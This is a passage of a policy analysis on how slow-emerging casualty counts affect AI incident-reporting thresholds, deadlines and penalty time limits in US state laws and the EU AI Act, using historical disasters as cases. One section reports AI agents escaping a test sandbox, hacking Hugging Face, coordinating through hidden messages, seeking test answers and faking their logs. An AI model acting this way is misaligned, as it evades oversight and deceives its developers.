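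Timing can help show that an outbreak caused deaths that were not attributed to it. In South Africa, excess deaths were 2.7 times the reported Covid-19 toll, but the two figures rose and fell closely together from week to week, with a correlation of 0.93. A regulator with 40 death certificates and a similar pattern in excess deaths would have a fairly good argument that the certificates had missed at least 11 people.

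Courts have been less receptive when a case is about particular victims. The clearest example comes from Bergamo, an Italian province that Covid-19 hit very hard in early 2020. Prosecutors accused national and regional officials of negligence for failing to extend a strict lockdown zone to the towns of Alzano Lombardo and Nembro. According to the charges set out by the Tribunale di Brescia (2023), 4,148 fewer people would have died in the province if the zone had been in place from February 27. The prosecutors used that estimate to support a charge of negligently causing an epidemic, and also charged the officials with the manslaughter of 57 named people.

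In June 2023, the judges who handle cases against ministers dropped the charges against former prime minister Giuseppe Conte and former health minister Roberto Speranza. According to ANSA (2023), they said the documents "completely lack evidence" that the 57 were among the 4,148. If three in five of the province's deaths had been avoidable, about 34 of the 57 would probably have lived, but nobody could have shown which 34. Toxic tort plaintiffs face the same difficulty when a town has more cancers than expected.

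The judges also held that the epidemic offense covers only people who spread germs, not people who fail to stop them. Prosecutors disputed this reasoning when they asked to close the last part of the inquiry, which also ended without a trial, according to Espansione TV's *Inchiesta gestione Covid, archiviato anche l'ultimo filone* (2024).

The Bergamo decision is probably less of an obstacle for an AI regulator than it first appears. Manslaughter is a crime against a particular person, so prosecutors have to connect the defendant's conduct to that person's death. The AI threshold is a number, and a civil penalty for failing to report an incident doesn't depend on who the victims were. The developer also wouldn't have to spread germs itself, since a material contribution is enough. But the 4,148 figure was an estimate of what would have happened under a different policy, and a regulator's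 estimate of deaths without the AI model's help would be just as hypothetical.

### Connecting the deaths to an AI model

Even a perfect death toll says nothing about where a disease came from. To show that a pandemic was an AI catastrophe, a regulator would also have to prove three things:

1. The cases came from one release. Genetic sequencing of patients' samples can show whether they share a recent source. This favors confirmed deaths, because an excess count comes with no samples.
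2. The people responsible for the release used the model. The evidence would be conversation logs, seized computers or a confession.
3. The model gave them expert-level help that materially contributed to the harm. If they already had the skills, or the model repeated what any textbook would have told them, the developer has a good defense.

The first step could be difficult even with good samples. Scientists still disagree about the origin of the virus that causes Covid-19, though it is one of the most closely studied in history. A shared source also doesn't show that a virus came from a laboratory or that anyone released it deliberately.

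Uncertainty at each step lowers the chance that the whole claim is true. Suppose there is a 90% chance that more than 50 people died, an 80% chance that one deliberate release killed them, and a 60% chance that the model materially contributed to it. If these are independent, the chance that all three are true is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6, or about 43%. The regulator could still win, because American courts usually ask whether each element of a case is more likely than not, rather than multiplying the probabilities. The model's contribution is the least certain element in this example, and a more accurate death count would not make it more certain.

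## Disasters whose death tolls rose or stayed disputed for decades

After Hurricane Maria hit Puerto Rico on September 20, 2017, the island's government said for most of a year that 64 people had died. It then adopted an excess-mortality estimate of 2,975. Both figures are above 50, so under an AI statute with a 50-death threshold, the choice between them would have affected only the date the threshold was crossed. In other disasters, the counting method can move that date by decades or determine whether the threshold was ever crossed.

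### Hurricane Maria

The death toll of 64 dates from December 2017 (Santiago, Shoichet and Kravarik, 2018) and depended on death certificates. Puerto Rico had no clear guidelines for certifying deaths in a disaster, so many certificates left out the storm's role (Cunningham, 2018). If a dialysis patient died because the power was out, the certificate might mention only kidney failure.

The government then commissioned George Washington University to estimate excess deaths from September 2017 through February 2018. The university's researchers estimated 2,975, with a 95% interval of 2,658 to 3,290. Governor Ricardo Rosselló made that figure the official toll on August 28, 2018, "even though it is an estimate", according to Democracy Now!'s *Puerto Rico Increases Hurricane Death Toll to 2,975* (2018). The figure may be too low, because the researchers thought storm deaths could have continued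 after February (Axios' *Hurricane Maria's official death count raised to 2,975 after study* (2018)).

A Harvard-led survey had produced a higher figure that May: 4,645 extra deaths by the end of 2017, with a 95% interval of 793 to 8,498. The interval is wide because the survey found few deaths. The roughly 3,300 households surveyed reported 38 deaths since the storm, about 15 more than expected at the previous year's death rate, and the researchers scaled up that excess to an island of more than three million people. The interval includes 2,975, so the two studies don't really conflict.

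Spread evenly over the study period, 2,975 deaths is about 18 a day, so the toll would pass 50 on the third day. The deaths weren't evenly spread, but it seems safe to say the toll passed 50 in September 2017. Eleven months later, the government accepted the estimate of 2,975.

### The September 11 attacks

New York's list of September 11 victims first shrank and then grew. In late September 2001 the city listed more than 6,000 people as dead or missing. Officials removed duplicates and people who turned up alive, and by January 2004 the toll at the World Trade Center was 2,749.

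New York City's medical examiner later added three deaths from illness to the toll of the September 11 attacks. Felicia Dunn-Jones, a lawyer caught in the dust cloud, died of a lung disease in February 2002 and was added in May 2007. Leon Heyward was added in 2009 and Jerry Borg in 2011. These three and a missing woman whom a court had recognized as a victim brought the New York toll to 2,753. The total for all the attacks is 2,977, not counting the hijackers.

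The New York Fire Department keeps a separate count of members who have died of illnesses it links to the World Trade Center. By September 2023 that count had reached 343, the same number of firefighters who were killed on September 11, 2001. The medical examiner was deciding whether to add a name to a list of homicides, which requires more certainty than adding a name to a memorial or accepting someone into a health program.

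If the same dust had spread through Lower Manhattan without the attacks killing anyone, the medical examiner's list would have had three names after ten years. The fire department's death count would have passed 50 by 2023 at the latest. Serious injuries would probably have crossed the threshold much sooner, since within six months 332 firefighters had developed a cough that kept them off work for at least four weeks.

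### Bhopal

On the night of December 2, 1984, toxic gas escaped from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. Union Carbide, an American company, owned 50.9% of the business that ran the plant. Most accounts give the official count of immediate deaths as 2,259. Amnesty International has estimated that more than 7,000 people died in the first days.

The later official figures come from litigation, and Supreme Court of India's *Union of India v. Union Carbide Corporation* (2023) collects them:

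| Date | Deaths | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| April 1988 | 2,660 | The Indian government's figure in a High Court order |
| May 1989 | About 3,000 | The figure before the Supreme Court when it explained the settlement |
| December 2010 | 5,295 | Compensation cases |
| October 2022 | 5,479 | Updated compensation cases |

Claim courts worked through the cases from 1992 to 2004, according to Janata Weekly's *Why Victims of the 1984 Bhopal Gas Tragedy are Yet to Find*. A death in 1984 could therefore enter the official total ten or more years later, when a court ruled on the family's claim. Some people certainly died of the gas after 1989, but the increase in the official total does not show that more than 2,000 did.

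Union Carbide's $470 million settlement in 1989 assumed 105,000 dead and injured. The claim courts eventually recognized about 573,000. Nearly all of the increase was in minor injuries, which rose from an assumed 50,000 to 527,727 in the 2022 figures. In the same figures, permanent disabilities fell from an assumed 30,000 to 5,125, and injuries of the "utmost severity" fell from 2,000 to 23. The Supreme Court thought officials might have changed how they categorized cases.

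The number of victims can grow more than fivefold while the number in the worst categories falls, which matters for a threshold based on *serious* injury. At Bhopal, both numbers were so large that thousands of people would have counted under even the strictest definition.

In 2010 the Indian government asked for more compensation for the Bhopal gas disaster, partly because the 1989 estimate of deaths had been too low. The Supreme Court refused in March 2023. One campaigner said victims' groups had tried for 12 years to get the correct figures before the court, according to *Why did SC dismiss curative petition for additional compensation for Bhopal gas*.

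In 1991 the court had tried to provide for late illness by telling the government to buy eight years of medical insurance for about 100,000 people who had no symptoms yet, including children not yet born. The government never bought the policies. They would have worked like a closed counting window, because someone who first fell ill in the tenth year would not have been covered.

### Minamata

People at Bhopal knew within hours that something terrible had happened, but in the Japanese city of Minamata, people fell ill for years before the government accepted the cause. A factory owned by the chemical company Chisso released methylmercury into the sea, where it built up in fish and poisoned the people who ate them.

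The factory's hospital reported the first patients to the local health office on May 1, 1956, and interviews then found cases going back to about 1953. By October 1959 doctors had diagnosed 76 people, 29 of whom had died, according to a judgment on the Courts of Japan website. The number of people dead or seriously ill had therefore passed 50 by then at the latest, though the number of deaths had not.

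The cause took longer to establish. Researchers favored manganese in early 1957, and in 1958 a health ministry official suggested thallium, manganese or selenium. In November 1959 an advisory council told the health minister that the main cause was an organic mercury compound. The next day, the minister dissolved the subcommittee that had done the work. Around the same time, a doctor at the factory's hospital fed its wastewater to a cat, which developed similar signs of disease. Chisso stopped the experiments and kept the result secret.

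The government did not officially blame mercury from Chisso's factory until September 1968, four months after the company had stopped the process that produced it. Under a rule that counted casualties only after the state accepted their cause, the threshold would have been crossed almost nine years late, too late to prevent any of the later poisoning.

People still disagree about who has Minamata disease. Under government guidance from 1971, a single symptom could be enough if mercury had contributed to it. Guidance from 1977 normally required a combination, such as loss of feeling together with poor coordination. By the end of March 2026, officials in the two prefectures around Minamata had certified 2,284 patients (Jiji Press' *Japan to Begin Minamata Disease Survey as Early as This Year*, 2026). They had received around 33,000 applications (Ground News' *Decades Later, the Dispute over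 Minamata Disease Remains Unresolved*).

Many others received help without certification. A 1995 settlement gave relief to more than 10,000 people who agreed to drop their claims, according to *Minamata Disease at Fifty*. A 2009 law made about 38,000 people eligible for payments or medical benefits and left out nearly 9,700 because of their age or where they had lived, The Independent reported. The toll is a few thousand or tens of thousands, depending on whether those who received relief count as patients.

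Much of the recent litigation has been about how long after eating contaminated fish a person can fall ill. The answers differ widely:

| Source | Longest delay before symptoms |
|---|---|
| National government, appealing the Osaka ruling in 2023 | Usually a month, about a year at most |
| Supreme Court, 2004 | Four years after the person stops eating the fish |
| Kumamoto District Court, 2024 | About ten years, allowing for late detection |
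| Osaka District Court, 2023 | More than ten years in some cases |

The Osaka court found that all 128 plaintiffs had Minamata disease and awarded each one damages, according to Japan's Ministry of the Environment's *ノーモア・ミナマタ訴訟の各地裁判決について* (2024). Six months later, the Kumamoto court found that only 25 of 144 plaintiffs had it. Those 25 also received nothing, because the court held that a 20-year limit on claims had started when each person fell ill (Jiji Press, *原告全員の請求棄却 一部を水俣病認定も「除斥期間」*, 2024).

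A different company caused a second outbreak of Minamata disease in Niigata. In April 2024 a court there recognized 26 of 47 plaintiffs as victims and ordered the company to pay damages (The Japan Times' *Court orders damages over Niigata Minamata disease* (2024)). Certification also remains unsettled. In March 2026 a ruling in Niigata overturned officials' refusals to certify eight people (Courts of Japan's *水俣病認定申請棄却処分取消等請求事件* (2026)), but six weeks later the Fukuoka High Court rejected seven applicants from Minamata (Pressenza's *EcoWaste Coalition honors Hideo Ikoma, seeks justice for all Minamata disease sufferers* (2026)).

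A thorough early survey might have settled some of this. The government was planning the first health survey under the 2009 law in April 2026. By then, many of the people who ate the fish in the 1950s had died.

### Chernobyl

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on April 26, 1986. The Soviet government at first reported two deaths. *Health effects due to radiation from the Chernobyl accident* (2011), a review by the United Nations radiation committee, UNSCEAR, attributes the two immediate deaths to injuries other than radiation. Doctors confirmed acute radiation sickness in 134 plant staff and emergency workers, 104 of them within several days. Twenty-eight of the 134 died within four months, bringing the death toll to 30.

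The cause of later deaths is less clear. Another 19 of the 134 died between 1987 and 2006: five of cancer, six of sudden cardiac arrest, seven of other diseases and one of an injury. UNSCEAR thinks radiation was usually not responsible. Separately, 15 people who had been children or adolescents at the time of the accident had died of thyroid cancer by 2005. The confirmed toll therefore depends on which of these groups belong in it:

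| Deaths included | Running total |
|---|---|
| Radiation sickness in 1986 | 28 |
| The two workers killed by injuries | 30 |
| Thyroid cancer, by 2005 | 45 |
| Other cancers among survivors of radiation sickness, by 2006 | 50 |
| All other deaths among those survivors, by 2006 | 64 |

The count in the fourth row is one death short of the threshold, which requires *more than* 50. Even that count may be too high, since some of the thyroid cancers would have occurred without the accident. If the last row is right, the death toll probably passed 50 around 2000.

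WHO's *Chernobyl* (2005), a press release about a large international review, said that fewer than 50 deaths had been directly attributed to radiation by mid-2005. But it also mentioned "some 50" emergency workers and nine children, or about 59 people. Nuclear Engineering International's *Consequences for health* puts the number of workers at 47, which matches the 28 early deaths plus the 19 later ones, though some of the 47 died of other causes in later years. Adding the nine children gives 56, so "fewer than 50" is correct only if some of those people are excluded.

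Serious injuries are much easier to date. The 104 early diagnoses put the accident over the threshold within days. Even if no worker had fallen ill, thyroid cancer among people exposed as children would have put it over several years later. Those cases began to rise about five years after the accident and numbered more than 6,000 by 2005. UNSCEAR attributes a substantial fraction of them to radioactive iodine, mostly from contaminated milk. Almost 99% of the patients survived, so a count of deaths would have missed nearly all of them.

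(The 30-day casualty test in American nuclear law would probably have given zero, since it leaves out plant workers and no member of the public had acute radiation sickness. The property damage would have met the dollar tests many times over.)

The much larger figures for Chernobyl are projections. The 2005 review estimated that radiation would eventually kill up to 4,000 of the roughly 600,000 people most exposed, including about 2,200 emergency and cleanup workers. About 150,000 of the 600,000 would die of cancer anyway, so the projected deaths would raise that number by only about 3%, which would be hard to detect.

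The choice of population can greatly change the projected death toll. *The Other Report on Chernobyl (TORCH)* (Fairlie and Sumner, 2006) was written for a Green member of the European Parliament as a reply to the review. It projected 30,000 to 60,000 deaths, counting people far from the plant who each received a very small dose. Such estimates usually assume that risk is proportional to dose even at very low doses, so a tiny risk multiplied by hundreds of millions of people still gives thousands of deaths.

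UNSCEAR declined to project deaths among people who received low doses because it considered the uncertainty unacceptable. It said such models can be wrong by a factor of ten or more. If the estimate of 4,000 deaths were ten times too high, the corrected figure of 400 would still be well above the threshold. A developer could argue that the lowest doses may cause no extra deaths, and the evidence can't rule that out. This argument is weaker for the emergency workers, many of whom received much higher doses than the public.

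### When each disaster passed 50

These dates are when the harm passed 50, as far as anyone can now tell. Officials often learned of it or accepted it later.

| Disaster | Confirmed deaths | Serious injuries | Projected or estimated deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane Maria, September 2017 | By December 2017 | No reliable count | Probably September 2017 |
| September 11 attacks, 2001 | Same day | Same day | Not needed |
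| World Trade Center dust alone | Not by 2011 on the medical examiner's list; by 2023 on the fire department's | Probably by early 2002 | No agreed projection |
| Bhopal, December 1984 | Within a day | Within a day | Not needed |
| Minamata, from about 1953 | After October 1959 | By October 1959 | No useful projection until the cause was known |
| Chernobyl, April 1986 | Around 2000, 2005 or not by 2006, depending on which deaths count | Within days | 1986 |

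According to a scientist on the 2005 review, Soviet scientists estimated in 1986, the year of the accident, that Chernobyl would cause close to 4,000 deaths.

By WHO's count, Chernobyl stayed below 50 confirmed deaths for 19 years, but it passed 50 serious injuries in its first days. The AI statutes count both, so a regulator would not have needed to wait for the deaths or rely on a disputed projection. Minamata and the World Trade Center dust would also have reached the threshold earlier through serious injuries than through deaths. Including "or serious injury to" in the threshold probably makes it more workable for slow harm than any rule about late deaths could.

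This advantage depends on early victims who are clearly ill. If only 40 workers at Chernobyl had developed radiation sickness, rather than 134, the count would have stayed below 50 until the thyroid cancers appeared about five years later.

Smaller versions of the other disasters would also have been harder to classify. Puerto Rico's first count was about 2% of the later estimate. If officials had counted the same share of deaths after a storm that killed 2,000 people, they would have confirmed only 43. The prefectures around Minamata certified about 7 patients for every 100 applications they received, so an outbreak with 700 applications might have produced 48 certified patients.

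We can't tell from five famous disasters how often this happens. They are famous partly because they harmed so many people, so their totals were rarely close to 50. They also left unusually clear evidence. Few things other than radiation cause acute radiation sickness, thyroid cancer is normally very rare in young children, and Minamata's first known patients came from the same district and went to the same hospital.

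A chemical that slightly raised the rate of a common cancer across a whole country would leave none of these signs, and nobody would have listed it as a disaster. Even at Chernobyl, UNSCEAR concluded that the public's doses were too low for any study to detect an increase in solid cancers overall. A legislature that set a counting window based only on disasters people had noticed would therefore probably make it too short.

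## When the duty to report an AI incident begins

In 1959 a doctor at Chisso's factory hospital in Minamata had evidence that the company's wastewater caused Minamata disease, and Chisso kept it secret. The AI statutes are meant to prevent such secrecy by requiring developers to report a critical safety incident to the state within days. When harm develops slowly, the event that triggers this deadline matters much more than the number of days allowed.

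### What starts the clock in each state

California gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident after "discovering" it, but the California Legislature did not define "discovering." According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), developers there have to report only when an incident has definitely happened. On that view, a company that thinks its model probably helped a poisoner can keep investigating without starting the 15-day period.

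The Illinois General Assembly chose a reporting deadline of 72 hours, starting when the developer learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. The 72 hours can start before anyone at the company has reached a conclusion, so a slow internal investigation doesn't extend the deadline.

In New York, a developer has 72 hours to report from either "a determination that a critical safety incident has occurred" or learning the same kind of facts as in Illinois, according to IRMI, an insurance education company. Governor Hochul had first proposed California's 15 days. In her memo on signing the original act, she promised 72 hours but mentioned only a determination, as quoted in the law firm DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The final amendment includes both starting events, according to DWT's *NY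 Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

The "or" in New York's text makes it somewhat unclear which event starts the reporting period. A developer that has enough facts on March 1 to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, but makes no determination until April 1, could argue that a report on April 3 is on time. The better reading is that the earlier event controls, because otherwise the words about reasonable belief would have almost no effect. The sponsor's announcement, New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, also describes a duty to report whenever a developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred.

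All three states have a faster rule for emergencies. A developer that learns an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. This rule is less useful for slow harm. It applies only to critical safety incidents, and if "materialization" requires the threshold number of victims, a poisoning with 20 victims may not be one yet. A carcinogen that people drank ten years ago also rarely poses an imminent risk.

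Members of the public can also report incidents. In California, they use the same online portal as developers (Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*). A cancer doctor or a county health department will probably notice a cluster of disease well before a software company does. However, officials must review developers' reports but only "may" review the public's.

### Waiting for the fifty-first casualty

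Two hypothetical outbreaks, each of which has just reached 51 casualties, show when the length of the deadline matters. The first is an epidemic in which the total doubles every week, and the second is a slow disease that makes six more people seriously ill each year.

| | When the clock starts | 72 hours later | 15 days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic | 51 | 69 | 225 |
| Slow disease | 51 | 51 | 51 |

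New York's deadline is much better than California's for the epidemic, but neither is better for the slow disease. If the duty to report began at the first casualty instead of the fifty-first, the epidemic would be reported about 40 days earlier and the slow disease more than eight years earlier.

In the case of the poisoned reservoir, someone also has to connect the poisoning to the model. If police find the poisoner's conversations with the model in 2037, the duty to report begins that year on the event reading and in 2039 on the count reading. Nearly 40 people will be ill in 2037 if cases have appeared at a steady rate. By either date, everyone who will get sick drank the water long ago, so the report can't prevent their exposure. It could still lead to earlier screening and treatment, and prompt the state to ask whether the model has helped anyone else.

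The duty might also never begin, because nobody has to tell a developer how many people have fallen ill. A company that never hears about the fifty-first case has neither discovered the incident nor learned the facts that would trigger the duty. Large developers must describe in their safety frameworks how they identify critical safety incidents, but they can mostly decide for themselves how thoroughly to look.

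*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police during testing in July 2026. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the department in early October. The police complained of a delay of roughly two months. Most of that delay came before Anthropic knew about the tip, so a deadline that runs from discovery wouldn't have shortened that part.

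The rules on follow-up are weaker still, since in all three states a developer that learns more after its first report "may" file an amended one. The first report of an explosion will usually contain most of what matters, but the first report of a slow disease might cover only three patients, and the developer could stay silent about the next 48. The state could argue that crossing the threshold is a new incident with its own deadline, at least if the first report concerned something else, such as stolen weights. That argument is harder to make if the developer has already reported the poisoning itself.

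### The European deadlines

The European Union's AI Act avoids the counting problem because one death is enough to require a report. Article 73 covers "high-risk" systems, which include some used in medical devices, hiring and critical infrastructure. Their providers must report a serious incident as soon as they establish a causal link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. For a death, they must report as soon as they suspect the link. The Act also sets final deadlines, counted from when the provider becomes aware of the incident.

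Chatbots and other general-purpose models mostly come under a separate rule. Developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025, which OpenAI and Anthropic signed, sets specific deadlines for meeting that requirement.

| Harm | Article 73 | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
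| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate period | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days | 15 days |

The Code's reporting periods start when the developer becomes aware of its model's *involvement* in an incident. Article 73 is less clear. A provider that knows a patient died, but not that its system played a part, could argue that it wasn't yet aware of a "serious incident", because the Act defines one as something the system led to.

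That definition includes harm the system causes indirectly. In draft guidance from September 2025, the European Commission interpreted this to cover a system that misreads a scan and leads a doctor to give the wrong treatment. The guidance helps include harm that arises through a long chain of causes, but someone still has to trace the harm back to the system. In November 2025 the Commission also proposed postponing the main obligations for high-risk systems, in some cases until August 2028.

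Under the Code, the reservoir developer would have ten days to report after learning in 2037 that its model was involved, because the first victim had died three years earlier. This deadline would apply even if nobody knew whether there were 12 victims or 60. The developer would then have to send an update at least every four weeks until the incident was resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. If the disease kept appearing for twenty years, that could mean about 260 updates. But the developer would probably call the incident resolved once it had fixed the model, so the updates would stop while people were still falling ill.

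### The break-in at Hugging Face

California's reporting rule faced its first prominent test in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed what it called "an unprecedented cyber incident", according to Law360's *OpenAI Says AI Agent Hacked Startup Platform During Testing*. Two of its models had escaped their testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

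The San Francisco news site Mission Local reported in September that the agents had exploited a software flaw to reach the internet and left secret messages for one another. They were trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test that OpenAI had given them. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack. They also faked parts of their own activity logs.

At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, said the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. That is easy to accept for three of the four kinds of critical safety incident. Weight theft and loss of control both require a death or an injury, and no death or injury was reported. The break-in was a cyberattack without human oversight, which is on the statutory list, but nothing suggested harm near $1 billion.

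The fourth kind, deception, is harder to decide. Faking activity logs looks like an attempt to subvert the developer's monitoring. The statute exempts deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", but OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, which isn't obviously the same as testing whether the agents would lie about it. The state's best argument is therefore that the episode didn't show "materially increased catastrophic risk". That argument is defensible, but an official who had read that 700 agents attacked another company could reasonably have rejected it.

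The timing is also unclear. OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May. The outside investigators it admitted, from the research groups METR and Redwood Research, studied only June 26 to July 13 and agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, said it remained an open question what OpenAI knew and when. If the incident had been reportable, California's deadline would have depended on the answer. In Illinois, the reporting period could have started in May if what the company saw then was enough for a reasonable belief.

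(California's attorney general has since sued OpenAI over the attack, as Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, reported.)

OpenAI notified authorities in the European Union, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief. The Code of Practice lists serious cybersecurity breaches as a separate kind of incident, so the duty to report one can begin before anyone is hurt.

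### Proposals to change the rule

In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against a year earlier. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems or accessing confidential information. One expert pointed out that costly requirements could also hold back OpenAI's competitors (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Whatever OpenAI's motive, monitoring would address a weakness in the law, because the reporting deadline runs from the discovery of an incident, and a developer that isn't monitoring its models may not discover one.

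Senator Wiener thinks the vetoed SB 1047 was a better law, and he told Mission Local that it would have covered the break-in. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

GovAI's brief recommends mandatory reports of near misses, including those during training, evaluation and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of the more serious events, rules on the data that developers must keep, and trials of a safe harbor for companies that report early and openly. The data rules matter most for slow harm. If a disease takes ten years to appear, an early report is of limited use unless someone has kept the conversations that would show what the model did.

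On November 18 the state published recommendations from a review that Newsom ordered in September. They include expanded incident reporting, independent testing of models at every stage, and power for the state to order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026)). The announcement's summary includes no new reporting deadline or starting event. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

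Federal guidance may also broaden reporting. In October, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance on what Hoefer calls control incidents, in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set. The guidance covers these incidents even if they affect nobody outside the developer, and it also covers near misses. The Hugging Face attack looks like a clear example of a control incident. All three state laws let officials designate federal rules or guidance that developers can follow in place of the state reporting duty, but only if those rules or guidance are about as strict as the state's requirements or stricter.

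### Duties that begin with suspicion

Makers of chemicals, household goods and medical devices have had to report suspected dangers for decades. The time to report starts when a company has information that points to a danger, even if no one has proved it yet.

| US regime | What starts the clock | Time to report |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic Substances Control Act, section 8(e) | Information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a chemical presents a substantial risk of injury | 30 days under agency guidance; 24 hours for emergency contamination |
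| Consumer Product Safety Act, section 15(b) | Information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or poses an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death | 24 hours, normally after no more than 10 working days of investigation |
| Medical device reports | Information that reasonably suggests a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury | 30 days; 5 working days if urgent action is needed |

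The chemical rule suits latent disease best because it doesn't require a victim. A study that finds tumors in rats can trigger the duty to report decades before the first human cancer. The closest equivalent for AI would be a duty to report test results showing that a model can give expert help with a slow poison. The state laws partly do this by requiring large developers to send regular summaries, but those cover only risks from internal use.

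The device rule handles follow-up better. A manufacturer that obtains required information it didn't have for the first report must send it within 30 days. It must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a repeat would be likely to cause a death or serious injury, so the rule in effect covers near misses.

Consumer product companies can report without admitting that their product is defective. Hoefer explains that a similar protection matters for AI because a candid report shows what failed and when the company found out, which helps plaintiffs and prosecutors as well as engineers. The AI statutes exempt incident reports from public records laws, but the exemption doesn't keep the reports from officials who can sue. In Illinois, the developer must send its report to both the attorney general and the emergency agency.

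### Late reports and too many reports

A company may report late even when its duty to report begins early. In 1981 DuPont learned that PFOA, a chemical it used to make Teflon, had passed from a pregnant worker to her fetus. The Environmental Protection Agency said DuPont should have reported this under the chemical rule, which requires notice "immediately". The agency got the information in 2001, from a lawyer for people who lived near one of the company's plants. DuPont settled this and related charges in 2005 for $16.5 million without admitting liability. The twenty-year delay is a reason to doubt any duty that relies on a company to report evidence against itself.

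Gree, a Chinese appliance maker, agreed to pay $91 million in 2021 because it had waited months to report dehumidifiers that could catch fire.

Medical device manufacturers often report late too. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers to the US Food and Drug Administration* (Everhart et al., 2025) covers more than four million reports received from late 2019 through 2022. About 71% arrived within the 30-day deadline, and about 9% took more than six months.

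The same figures also show the opposite problem, which is too many reports to investigate. About two-thirds of the reports concerned malfunctions, and no regulator can investigate millions of those one at a time. The Environmental Protection Agency had a smaller version of this problem in the 1990s, when it offered to limit penalties for chemical companies that handed over overdue studies. Companies sent in more than 10,000, which suggests they had been reporting too little, but also left the agency with far more to read.

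### How much suspicion should be enough

A simple calculation gives a starting point. If reviewing a report costs C, and early notice of a real incident prevents harm worth B, a report is worth having when the probability p that the incident is real satisfies

p > C / B.

If a report costs $50,000 to review and a valid one brings a benefit of $10 million, reporting breaks even when the chance that a report is valid is 0.5%, or one in 200. The system would still pay for itself if 199 of every 200 borderline reports were false alarms.

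The formula leaves out how false alarms affect the people who read them. A reviewer who has seen 150 harmless reports will probably read the next one less carefully, which lowers B for every real incident. This danger is smaller for AI than for medical devices in one respect, because only a few companies train frontier models, while thousands make devices. But a popular chatbot has hundreds of millions of users, and many of them ask about poisons for a novel or a chemistry exam. If companies had to report every suspicious conversation, the state would receive more reports than it could handle. It would receive far fewer if they had to report only when a model's help appeared to be linked to an actual release or injury.

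The benefit of early notice also varies with the type of harm. If a town is still drinking contaminated water, early notice could prevent most of the illness, and a weak suspicion should be enough to require a report. If the exposure ended years ago, the benefit comes mostly from screening, earlier treatment and preventing a repeat, so it makes sense to require somewhat better evidence. But a developer often won't know which situation it is in when it first suspects harm.

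*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, describes a similar dilemma for AI policy as a whole, in which acting too soon can entrench bad rules and waiting can leave people exposed. The choice is easier for a single incident because a report can be provisional. A legislature could require a short notice once a developer has reason to suspect that its model contributed to a serious injury, state that the notice is not an admission, and require updates. Updates could be more frequent when the harm grows faster. An annual casualty figure would be enough for a disease that adds six cases a year, while an epidemic that doubles every week would need a new figure every few days.

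## Time limits on civil penalties when the harm comes late

Under SB 53, a developer that fails to report an AI incident can owe California up to $1 million, but the state may have only a year to sue. For most of the conduct the law penalizes, that year starts when the developer breaks the rule, which can be long before anyone falls ill.

### Penalties for conduct, not for deaths

The California Legislature attached a civil penalty to four kinds of failure. A large developer can owe one if it:

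- doesn't publish or send a required document;
- makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, its management of that risk, or its compliance with its own safety framework;
- doesn't report a critical safety incident;
- doesn't follow its own framework.

The amount of the civil penalty depends on how serious the violation is, and only the attorney general can sue for it. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to the California State Assembly's analysis.

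SB 53 has no penalty for the catastrophe itself. If a developer's model contributed to 5,000 deaths, but the developer had followed its framework, published honest documents and reported on time, it would owe nothing under this law. (Smaller frontier developers also have to report incidents, but the penalties cover only large ones.)

Only the failure to report requires an incident to have happened. A developer that skips a safety test it promised to run violates its framework that day, whether or not anyone gets hurt. The deadline for suing over the skipped test can therefore pass before the first death.

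Illinois uses nearly the same list and adds a penalty for skipping the annual audit. Illinois and New York both cap the penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The Illinois text does not specify whether a violation still counts as the first if the state can no longer sue over it.

### Which limit applies in California

SB 53 sets no limitation period of its own, so one of the state's general periods has to apply. There are four candidates:

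| Provision | Period | What it covers | Fit with an SB 53 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code of Civil Procedure 340(b) | 1 year | Suits on a statute for "a forfeiture or penalty to the people of this state" | Close |
| Code of Civil Procedure 338(a) | 3 years | Other liabilities that a statute creates | Excludes penalties |
| Code of Civil Procedure 343 | 4 years | Claims that no other provision covers | Relevant only if nothing else applies |
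| Business and Professions Code 17208 | 4 years | Claims under the Unfair Competition Law | Doesn't cover SB 53's own penalty |

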